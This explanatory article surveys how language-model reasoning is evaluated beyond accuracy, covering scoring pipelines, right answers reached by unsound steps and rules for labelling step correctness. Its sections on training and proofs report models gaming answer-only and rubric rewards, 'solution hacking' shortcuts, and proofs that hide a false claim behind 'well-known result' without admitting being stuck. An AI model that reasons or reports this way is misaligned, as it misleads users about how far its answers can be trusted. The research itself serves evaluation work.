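# Evaluating language-model reasoning and structured output beyond a single accuracy score

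## What an accuracy score records

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to measure and compare language models. The result is usually a single accuracy score, the share of questions on which the model's final answer matches the answer key. For example, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many subjects, GSM8K contains school-level math word problems, and MATH contains harder math problems. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) groups all three under final-answer scoring.

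*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out that announcements and technical reports for new models mostly reduce reasoning ability to answer accuracy, even on benchmarks with labels such as "graduate-level reasoning". Accuracy is informative but leaves out a good deal, which is easiest to see by following a single question through a test.

### From question to score

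Suppose a question asks how far a train travels in one hour if it covers 126 kilometres in three, and the answer key lists 42. The evaluator first puts the question in a prompt with added instructions, such as to write the answer on the last line. *AbductionBench* (2026), a benchmark about inferring explanations from evidence, has two such templates for its single-prompt questions, one that requests the answer directly and one that also requests the intermediate steps.

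The model then writes its response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities, so a low temperature heavily favours the top candidates. Temperature zero means always taking the most probable token. Even that does not guarantee the same response twice, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators. The way a provider batches requests together, for example, can still change the response.

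The model may write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before or with its final answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, such traces began in 2022 as a prompting trick that improved answers to simple logic and mathematics problems. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, produce a trace without the trick because of their training.

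Next, a program extracts the final answer from the response, often by searching for a text pattern such as the word "Answer" followed by a letter. A grader then compares the extracted answer with the key. Exact matching is enough for a letter or a number. For free-form answers, many evaluators use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's output. *AbductionBench* uses exact matching for formally checkable answers and a judge for other explanations. The judge compares each explanation with a reference explanation and returns correct or incorrect.

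Last, the evaluator takes the average:

accuracy = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

where n is the number of questions and xᵢ is 1 if the answer to question i matches the key and 0 if it does not. A trace may run to thousands of words, and all that survives of it in the score is that 1 or 0. (A wrong key or a failed extraction can flip the digit too.)

Evaluators carry out these steps differently. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, sets the temperature to 0 for models without reasoning training and to 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends something else, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* as of late 2026. It runs some benchmarks once and others three or five times, averages over all the attempts, and calls the result pass@1, the rate of success on a first attempt. The research group Epoch AI keeps each provider's default temperature and publishes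 logs that show how it scored every answer. An accuracy figure therefore depends on the prompt, sampling settings and grader as well as the model, so two evaluators can report different figures for the same model on the same benchmark without either having made a mistake.

### What the average estimates

Even with the settings fixed, the average can stand for two different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider population of similar questions). Most leaderboard readers want to know generalized accuracy, because they would use the model on questions outside the benchmark.

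The uncertainty in an accuracy score depends on whether the score estimates benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, or generalized accuracy, which covers the larger population they stand for. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the usual standard error for generalized accuracy is the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, or √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, which is four percentage points. This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 88%. That interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed and only the model's variation from run to run counts. NIST found that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

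Both quantities, though, are averages of the same ones and zeros, so a better statistical model makes the estimate of correctness more precise but gives no information about how the language model reached its answers.

### Why the field settled on it

Accuracy is cheap to measure, objective and easy to compare. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 engineering guide, lists speed, low cost, objectivity and reproducibility among the strengths of grading by code. Among the weaknesses, it lists brittleness, meaning that code can reject acceptable answers in an unexpected form. A script can grade thousands of short answers at almost no cost and apply the same rule to every model, whereas checking the reasoning behind those answers requires a person or another model to read each step. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* notes that automated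 benchmarks are especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

Automated grading is convenient, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that it pushes evaluators towards what a machine can easily score and away from what they set out to measure.

Evaluations now rely somewhat less on short answers. In version 5.0.1 of its index, Artificial Analysis gives 65% of the weight to longer tasks such as coding, office work and questions about long documents. It grades these with test suites, programmatic checks, rubrics and pairwise comparisons. These methods measure more than matching a number to an answer key does, but they still mostly grade the model's final output.

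### Two models and a hundred questions

An invented example shows how much can depend on the choice of measure. Two models answer the same 100 questions, and a program reads their responses. The program accepts only JSON, a text format that stores values under named fields, as in {"distance_km": 42}. The JSON must also match a schema, which formally describes the required fields, types and nesting. The response "The train covers 42 kilometres" is correct, but the program will reject it because it is not JSON.

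A reviewer also reads every trace and checks whether the reasoning is sound, meaning that every step the answer depends on is true or follows from what came before. Each row of the table counts only responses that passed the check in the row above.

| Responses out of 100 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 80 | 76 |
| Correct and in a usable format | 70 | 74 |
| Correct, in a usable format and soundly reasoned | 60 | 70 |

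Model A wins on accuracy by four points. Anyone who has to feed the answers into software should prefer Model B, which leads by four on usable accuracy, the share of responses that are both correct and accepted by the program. If the reasoning has to hold up as well, Model B's lead grows to ten. No response changed between the rows. (With only 100 questions and a standard error of about four points, Model A's lead on accuracy was never secure anyway.)

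Because the format check comes before the reasoning check, the table doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound in the ten correct answers from Model A that failed on format. Model A would have 70 correct and soundly reasoned answers in total if all ten were sound, and 60 if none were. Model B would have between 70 and 72. Model B therefore at least ties on soundness, but with slightly different numbers the question would have stayed open. An evaluator who wants to know about soundness should count it separately before combining it with other criteria.

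The example separates three questions: is the answer right, is the reasoning sound, and can a program use the output? A response can succeed on any one of these and fail on another. A correct answer can rest on unsound reasoning, which is called unsound success. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* also describes the reverse case, where an almost correct chain of steps ends in a wrong answer and gets the same accuracy score as a wild guess that is wrong. A perfectly formed JSON object can also contain the wrong number.

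Benchmarks are often designed to accept some variation in how a model writes its answer. Artificial Analysis lists robust extraction and flexible validation among its principles, so that a model does not lose credit for an acceptable variation. This is fair if the aim is to measure knowledge, but it also means that a model can get credit for some answers that would cause a strict program to fail.

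The table can't answer a fourth question, whether success repeats, because each model answered each question only once. Model A might always get the same 80 of the 100 questions right, or it might have an independent 80% chance of getting each question right on every run. Its expected accuracy is 80% in both cases. Over two runs, however, it would get 80 questions right both times in the first case and an average of only 64 in the second (0.8 × 0.8 × 100). Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that this difference matters because operators can work around failures on a fixed and identifiable set of tasks, but not failures that change from run to run.

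A set of models that NIST analysed averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether logical statements hold. When the models attempted the same question repeatedly, their results were more consistent on the table task than on the logic task, which the averages alone don't show.

### The case for assessing the process

People disagree more about whether to measure the soundness of reasoning separately than about whether output should be usable. *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a May 2026 guide for researchers, makes a full case for measuring it separately.

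Nwadike and colleagues begin by distinguishing three ways a model can reach a correct answer. One MMLU question asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model that has seen the phrase "appeal to ignorance" can recall it, which they call memorization. A question from another benchmark asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are. The association between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the right option, which they call comprehension. They reserve the term "reasoning" for a search in which the model moves through intermediate states, and both the next step and when to stop depend on what it has found so far.

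A question meant to test one ability can end up testing another, and a correct answer counts the same toward accuracy either way. A model trained on ten thousand problems of a certain type may solve the next one by familiarity. If the test question itself was in the training data, the model may only have to reproduce the answer.

The guide also argues from computer science that a model with a common architecture performs a fixed depth of computation in a single pass, which produces one token, while a search may need any number of steps. A model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back, so the guide considers the trace the natural place for an evaluator to look. Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to test the trace for faithfulness, the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what determined the answer, and for what they call validity, which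 corresponds to soundness. They want mechanical checks where possible, such as verifying the arithmetic or replaying a tool call, and treat a judge's verdict against a rubric as weaker evidence.

Part of this case depends on defining reasoning as a search through intermediate steps. Under that definition, a score that ignores the steps cannot measure reasoning, but a reader who rejects the definition need not accept the conclusion. The argument from diagnosis is stronger because it needs no definition of reasoning. An accuracy score shows that a model failed on 20 questions, but not what to fix. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) note, for example, that drawing more samples can reduce random slips but does not correct an error that all the samples share. A developer who sees only the score cannot tell which of these problems the model has.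 Cai and colleagues present their scheme for matching remedies to failures as a hypothesis, so how much it would help developers is still unknown.

### The case for judging results

Many people who build and use these systems think this worry is overdone. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to qualify each success with a theory about its cause. In May 2026, his company's reasoning model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who is more sceptical about AI reasoning, made a comparison that supports his view. She said that AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, works through statistical associations that nobody can spell out, and that biologists use it because its predictions seem to work.

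Grading the process can also penalise good work. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers of coding agents against enforcing a rigid sequence of tool calls on complex tasks, because a model may take an unexpected but correct path. For a related reason, Anthropic separates the transcript of an agent's work from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

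There is also evidence that the answer is sometimes a good proxy for the reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a test on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro compared other models' solutions with reference solutions and judged both the answer and the process. The two verdicts very rarely disagreed. The proposed explanation is that such problems have so many possible answers that flawed reasoning seldom reaches the right one. But the test covers only one benchmark and one judge, and a judge that overlooks flaws would produce the same agreement. The explanation also applies less to multiple-choice questions, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

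Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone can check the result when it matters. Mathematical proofs best support Bubeck's position, because verifying the result means verifying the steps of the written proof, however untidy the model's trace was. Code with thorough tests is almost as strong a case. But someone who asks a model a question usually has no answer key and has to use past accuracy to predict whether the answer is right. That prediction is less reliable if the past answers came from recall or a shortcut that doesn't work on the new question. Mitchell concluded in Quanta that "you want the right answer for the right reason", so that people can trust these systems outside the fields where checking is easy.

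Accuracy would not be a sufficient measure even if only results mattered. Someone who cares only about results still loses out when the program rejects a correct response, or when a model that solved a problem on Monday fails on it on Tuesday.

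## Right answers reached by unsound reasoning

People usually read a high score on a reasoning benchmark as a sign that the model reasons well. That reading depends on four assumptions about each correct answer:

1. The answer was hard to guess.
2. The model had not memorised it.
3. A mistake in the reasoning would have changed it.
4. The answer key is right.

If all four hold, a correct answer is strong evidence of sound reasoning. But each can fail on ordinary questions, and then a model can earn a point for a correct answer it reached by unsound reasoning.

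### Testing the four assumptions

Guessing is easiest on multiple-choice questions, where ruling out two of four options leaves a 50% chance of guessing correctly. In *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks*, 21 models had to pick an option and justify their verdict on every option. The questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from a set of 500 questions about Amazon's cloud services. Scores were 10 to 45 percentage points lower than when only the choice was graded. Lucky guesses may not account for the whole drop, because a model can know why the right option is right and still explain poorly why another is wrong.

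A model can also reach the right answer through unsound reasoning when the answer is a small whole number. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu et al., 2025) gives an example with four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. One is counterfeit and has the wrong weight, and the question asks how few weighings on a balance will find it. The model starts by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. The second pair should be five grams heavier anyway, so seeing it drop reveals nothing about which coin is fake. The rest of the plan depends on that weighing, yet the final answer, 2, matches the key because there were few other plausible answers.

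A model can get the right answer from memory even when a question has many possible answers. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a small model answer competition problems without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on which of four benchmarks was used. One was AIME 2024, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random picks would include the right answer only 6.4% of the time.

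The figure was 83% for problems on which the model's written solution contained a "miracle step", a sudden jump to the correct result without a derivation, and 63% for other kinds of unsound success. Mang and colleagues think memorisation is a likely contributor, but the link is only a correlation, and the model may also have used cues in the question to narrow the range of possible answers. Knowing the answer does not seem to improve the reasoning, since Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, gave four smaller models the correct answer in the prompt and found no consistent improvement in reasoning quality.

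Mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose a model has to solve 5 − 2x = 1. It subtracts 5 from both sides but writes −2x = 4 instead of −2x = −4. It then divides by 2 instead of −2 and gets x = 2, which is correct. Sometimes a single mistake doesn't affect the final answer. In one of Mang and colleagues' examples, a model finds x = −5 instead of x = 5, but the required answer is only the absolute value of x.

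A pattern guessed from small cases is harder to spot, because every calculation may be correct. A model might check that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3 and conclude that it is always even. The conclusion is true, but three cases don't prove it. The same method would support the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, which holds for every whole number n from 0 to 39 but fails at 40.

If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a sound solution scores zero, and a model can match the key only by making a mistake or by having seen the wrong answer before. Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025), in *IMProofBench*, mention reports of substantial noise in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a widely used set of expert-level questions. A lenient comparison with the key can also reward unsound reasoning. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, accepted numerical answers within 5% of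 the key, so a rough estimate could earn the same credit as a derivation.

How much all this matters depends on how hard the questions are for the model. Let α be the share of attempts in which it reasons soundly, and ε the chance that unsound reasoning still ends in the right answer. If sound reasoning always succeeds, a formula from Ye and colleagues gives

accuracy = α + ε(1 − α)

where the second term is unsound success. Take ε = 0.1. A model that reasons soundly 90% of the time has an accuracy of 91%, and only about 1% of its correct answers are unsound. A model that reasons soundly 20% of the time has an accuracy of 28%, and 29% of its correct answers are unsound. The second model is no better at guessing. It just has many more failed attempts that might get lucky.

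### How often it happens

The best evidence comes from people who read the solutions. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) used 112 problems from MathArena, a platform run by ETH Zurich that tests models on recent competitions. Human judges marked the proofs in only those solutions that had a correct final answer. All 13 judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. When two of them marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time.

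Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, both from 2025, had similar accuracy on final answers, but requiring a valid proof cut Gemini's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Some of the failed proofs may have had gaps rather than false steps, but that would not easily explain such a large difference between the two models.

Mang and colleagues also tested leading models of 2025 on 32 questions for which every correct answer from their small model had relied on unsound reasoning. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The stronger models therefore had the same weakness, but because of how the questions were chosen, these rates are a poor guide to how often it appears on ordinary benchmarks.

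Audits of smaller models have produced higher rates. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 solutions to maths problems by Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, with its extended reasoning mode switched off, and had an LLM judge mark every step. In the responses with correct answers, 350 of 1,928 steps (18.2%) were marked wrong, and half of those responses (194 of 388) had at least one wrong step. That half probably overstates how often unsound reasoning led to a correct answer, since the answer need not depend on every step and a model may correct a slip later. Ye and colleagues had Claude judge about 2,000 responses from the older Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct ones. The results of both studies depend on how accurate the LLM judges were.

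Ren and colleagues have the most recent figures, from August 2026. They collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition and HLE problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for what they call solution hacking, in which a model reaches the right answer by search, enumeration, guessing or checking a candidate answer instead of the derivation the problem was meant to test. A panel of LLM judges flagged 8.2% of the correct answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 11.0% from Kimi-K3, 21.0% from GPT-5.5, 23.7% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 44.1% from GPT-4.1, included as a deliberately weak reference.

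The rate also rose with difficulty. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to HLE problems. The formula above predicts a rise, although these three figures include solutions with wrong answers.

Solution hacking differs from unsound success because the reasoning behind a hack can be sound, as in one of Ren and colleagues' examples. The problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model takes the sixth root, tests nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplies candidates until the product matches. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model searched instead of using number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so a matching product proves the answer, even if the problem was supposed to test something else.

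The comparison between models also needs some care because the voting rule differed. The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, and none judged its own work. A solution by one of these three counted as a hack only if both other judges agreed, while a solution by any other model needed two votes out of three. Gemini's low rate may partly reflect the stricter rule.

Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds. In a sample of 300 solutions labelled by PhD-level experts, the panel missed 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions, and misses outnumbered false alarms. But that balance depends on how common hacks are. With those error rates, the panel would undercount hacks only if their true rate were above about 30%, and would overcount them below that. The error rates also vary by type of problem. The panel flagged almost nothing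 on textbook problems, so its false-alarm rate is clearly much lower there. The true rates for the newest models could therefore be higher or lower than the published ones.

### Short answers compared with full proofs

Another way to look for right answers reached by unsound reasoning is to test the same models on short answers and on proofs. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built IMO-Bench for this purpose, and describe it in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. One part has 400 olympiad problems with short answers. Another has 60 problems, half basic and half advanced, that require full proofs, which experts mark from 0 to 7. The paper's scores are for models available in 2025.

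| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| o4-mini | 67.9% | 37.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |

Subtracting a model's proof score from its short-answer score does not show how often it reached right answers by unsound reasoning, because the two columns cover different problems and the proof scores include partial credit. Deep Think scores higher on basic proofs than on short answers. Comparing models within a column is fairer. The short-answer scores alone give no reason to prefer o3 to DeepSeek R1, since the two are almost level, but o3 earns nearly twice as many points on basic proofs.

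The advanced proof problems also provide evidence about possible memorisation. They include six problems taken unchanged from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and 18 that IMO medallists wrote for the benchmark. Grok 4 Heavy, a stronger version of Grok 4, scored 76.2% on the USAMO problems and 11.1% on the new ones. Deep Think scored 69.0% and 61.1%, so the new problems were not much harder for every model. Luong and colleagues suspect overfitting, though six problems is a small sample.

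### Sound understanding with a wrong answer

Accuracy can also understate what a model has understood. Much of the evidence comes from ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few before-and-after examples and applies it to a new grid. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* had a model attempt 160 of these puzzles three times each, and a separate judge model scored only its reasoning trace for understanding of the concept. The judge's score disagreed with the correctness of the answer in 38% of the 480 evaluations. That figure includes wrong answers with sound understanding as well as right answers with flawed reasoning, so it isn't the rate of unsound success alone.

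In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three 2025 models to state the rule as well as produce the grid, and judged the rules by hand. When o3 received the grids as text, with a number for each colour, about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept. For people, this was about 7%, although the researchers could not classify about 19% of the human rules.

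One puzzle, for example, asks for the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the right colour with a rule that sorted the least frequent colours by their code numbers and took the second smallest. Such a rule can fit every example, but it would fail if someone renumbered the colours.

When given the puzzles as images, the models instead stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. The rates were 40.0% and 29.2% for o3, and 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so the low accuracy partly reflected difficulty reading the images.

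*Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* describes a test in which models evaluate chains of logical operations that have been given unfamiliar names. At one level of difficulty, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 31 wrong answers, and its written reasoning was correct in all 31 cases.

Wrong answers with no wrong step seem to be rare in ordinary maths. Xie and colleagues' audit found only 18 among 609 wrong answers. A wrong answer from the small model in that audit was therefore good evidence of at least one wrong step, but its right answers did little to show that every step was correct.

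### Why rewarding only the answer can reinforce bad steps

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with the key, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A common version of the method gives each attempt the value

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

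where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and standard deviation come from all the attempts at that problem.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two reach the right answer, one by sound reasoning and one by a lucky jump. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful attempt gets a normalized score of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The training software applies that score to every token in the attempt. It therefore reinforces the lucky jump as strongly as the sound reasoning, and discourages any correct steps in the six failures. Xie and colleagues' audit suggests that correct steps are often discouraged this way, since 49.9% of the steps in wrong answers were correct.

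Answer-only training still favours sound reasoning on average, because sound reasoning earns the reward more often. In the earlier formula, the model can earn more reward by raising α, but also by raising ε, which means getting better at reaching right answers without sound reasoning. On very hard problems, most of the reward may come from unsound work. If a model reasons soundly in 2% of its attempts and reaches the right answer in 5% of the rest, about 71% of its rewards go to unsound work.

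Mang and colleagues trained two copies of a four-billion-parameter model, one on final answers alone and the other on scores against a rubric, a checklist of what a sound solution to each problem should contain. The rubric-trained copy produced 50 miracle steps, compared with 175 for the other. Given 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, it found at least one correct and sound solution for 62.6% of the problems, while the other copy did so for 26.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro both helped create the rubrics and judged the results, which could have favoured the rubric-trained copy, but a manual check found no such preference.

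Models can learn to exploit a rubric too. Xie and colleagues found that a model trained on one overall rubric score got stuck rewriting and rechecking its steps in 48.1% of its attempts at AIME 2025. When they tied each rubric item to the step it concerned, that rate fell to 26.5%, and the share of attempts with a right answer and no wrong step rose from 34.5% to 46.7%.

Newer commercial models often hack solutions less than their predecessors, even as this kind of training has spread. Ren and colleagues compared successive versions on the same problems and found that the rate of solution hacking fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus, the rate fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8.

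### The reply from complete proofs

Language models have quickly become better at writing full proofs, but results from 2025 suggest that lucky answers are still a concern. Early that year, *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reported that no model scored above 30% on the USAMO and most scored below 5%, with human graders citing flawed logic and unjustified assumptions. Later that year, *MathArena* (2025) reported that the best models scored below 40% on the IMO, even though the evaluators selected the best of 32 attempts at each problem.

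On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% in MathArena's evaluation, according to the website Enterprise DNA. Three AI models did the grading this time, so the scores are not strictly comparable with earlier ones, but a different grader can hardly account for such a large rise. In May 2026, the OpenAI model solved a famous open research problem, as Quanta Magazine described.

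A model that can prove new theorems is capable of long stretches of sound reasoning, and guessing cannot explain these results. The evidence is even stronger with a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. If the formal statement matches the intended problem, a proof that passes the check cannot have reached the right answer through unsound steps.

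Accepted proofs don't establish that the same model reasons soundly whenever it gives a right answer. Someone has checked the steps of an accepted proof, while most answers get no such check. Schmitt and colleagues' benchmark pairs research-level proof problems with related questions that have short answers. In results updated in 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the short answers but gave complete solutions to only about 49% of the proof problems. The mathematicians who wrote the problems marked the responses, and the correlation between the two kinds of score was 0.51. Part of the gap arises because a complete proof is harder to write than a correct number. But the graders also noticed that otherwise good arguments often concealed a single false claim, for example by calling it a "well-known result", and that models hardly ever reported being stuck.

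Asking models for rigour changes how they answer. Ren and colleagues told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% and the models abstained on 22.5% of problems. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%.

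## What makes a reasoning step correct

Any count of unsound solutions, including the one in Xie and colleagues' audit, depends on the definition of a wrong step. Researchers use different rules to label steps, and the same solution can get a very low score under one rule and a perfect score under another.

### Four criteria

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) surveys the criteria that researchers use and sorts them into four groups. The table applies them to the earlier question of how far a train travels in one hour if it covers 126 kilometres in three.

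| Criterion | What it requires | A step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The step agrees with the information in the question | "The train covers 162 kilometres in three hours." |
| Validity | The step contains no error and follows from earlier steps, or at least does not contradict them | "126 ÷ 3 = 43." |
| Coherence | Earlier steps supply what the step needs | "Half of the 84 kilometres is 42." (No earlier step mentions 84.) |
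| Utility | The step helps to reach the right answer | "126 is an even number." |

A step can pass one test and fail another. "126 is an even number" passes the first three tests. The step about 84 kilometres is true, since the train covers that distance in two hours, but the reader has to work out where the number came from. If a model misreads 126 as 162 and then writes 162 ÷ 3 = 54, the misreading is ungrounded, but the division is valid. A model that writes "most trains travel at 42 kilometres an hour, so the answer is 42" reaches the right answer through an invalid step.

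Coherence is the most subjective of the four, because people disagree about how much a solution may leave out. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well models find errors, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution holds. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a checker whose training labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, even if the step is true. By ProcessBench's standard, such a checker should flag some solutions too early. Early flags rose from 158 to 379 during training, which fits this explanation, but nobody has audited them to confirm it.

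A step's utility commonly means either that it makes progress along a known solution or that it leaves a model with a good chance of reaching the right answer. To estimate that chance, researchers have a model finish the solution several times from that step and count how often it gets the right answer. The result depends on the model as well as the step. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had two models label the steps of 1,000 solutions this way, and the labels agreed for only 79% of the steps.

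*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) defines a correct step as one that occurs in at least one solution with the right final answer. Under that definition, every step in a solution that reaches the right answer counts as correct, even if the reasoning is unsound.

A single label often mixes several criteria. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people marked a step as neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress, and negative otherwise. *VersaPRM* (2025) labels steps good, OK or bad. A true step can be bad if it takes too much effort to verify, and a sensible step can be good even if its direction later fails.

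### One slip under six rules

Even when people agree on the criteria, they still have to decide how much of the solution to consider when they judge a step, and what to do after an error. Suppose a group buys eight £7 tickets and two £3 programmes and pays with four £20 notes. A model works out the change:

1. The group pays 4 × 20 = £80.
2. The tickets cost 8 × 7 = £54.
3. The programmes cost 2 × 3 = £6.
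4. The total is 54 + 6 = £60.
5. Wait, 8 × 7 is 56, so the total is 56 + 6 = £62.
6. The change is 80 − 62 = £18.

The answer is right, but step 2 contains an error that step 5 corrects. The simplest rule is to judge each step on its own. Under that rule, step 4 is correct because 54 + 6 is 60.

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) judges a step together with its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. The premises of step 4 are steps 2 and 3. Its arithmetic is right but step 2 is wrong, so the paper calls step 4 an accumulation error and step 2 a native error. Step 3 is still correct because it does not use step 2. In the paper's experiments, language models identified errors 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately when they checked each step against only its premises.

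Yang and colleagues use two nearly equivalent rules. A step that builds on an error is wrong, and a step that corrects the error or starts a new, error-free approach is right. Neither rule covers step 3, which does none of these things.

Lightman and colleagues label nothing after the first error, partly to keep labelling costs down and to make it easier to compare their method with training on final answers. Zheng and colleagues also look only for the first error, because it is debatable whether later steps are correct. If a model finds x = 2 instead of x = 3 and then does flawless algebra with the 2, people can reasonably disagree about whether that algebra counts as correct.

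Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, label everything up to a given point instead of single steps. Let yₜ be 1 if the first t steps contain an error and 0 if they do not. Then

yₜ₊₁ ≥ yₜ

so once a solution has gone wrong, it stays wrong. For traces that backtrack, they propose removing whatever the model has retracted and judging only the derivation that remains. In the example, step 5 replaces both the £54 and the £60, which leaves no error.

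| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step alone | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 5 of 6 correct |
| Each step with its premises | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 4 of 6 correct |
| First error only | ✓ | ✗ | – | – | – | – | First error at step 2 |
| Everything so far | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 1 of 6 correct |
| Everything so far, minus retractions | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 3 of 6 correct |
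| Occurs in some correct solution | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 6 of 6 correct |

A model trained under one rule can do badly under another. Yang and colleagues tested three process reward models, which are trained to score each step, on two sets of solutions with correct final answers. In the first set, every step was correct. In the second, each solution contained an error that was later corrected. The best model accepted 98% of the first set as correct and 88% of the second. Acceptance fell from 93% to 59% for the second model and from 79% to 27% for the third. Yang and colleagues treat rejections of these solutions as mistakes, but under the "everything so far" rule, rejecting a solution with a corrected error is right.

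The score also depends on where one step ends and the next begins. If steps 2 to 4 were written as one paragraph and counted as one step, the score under the premise rule would be 3 of 4 instead of 4 of 6. Many researchers split a solution at blank lines, but Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions had a break after every fragment while others packed several steps into one paragraph, so they removed all the breaks and had a language model put in new ones.

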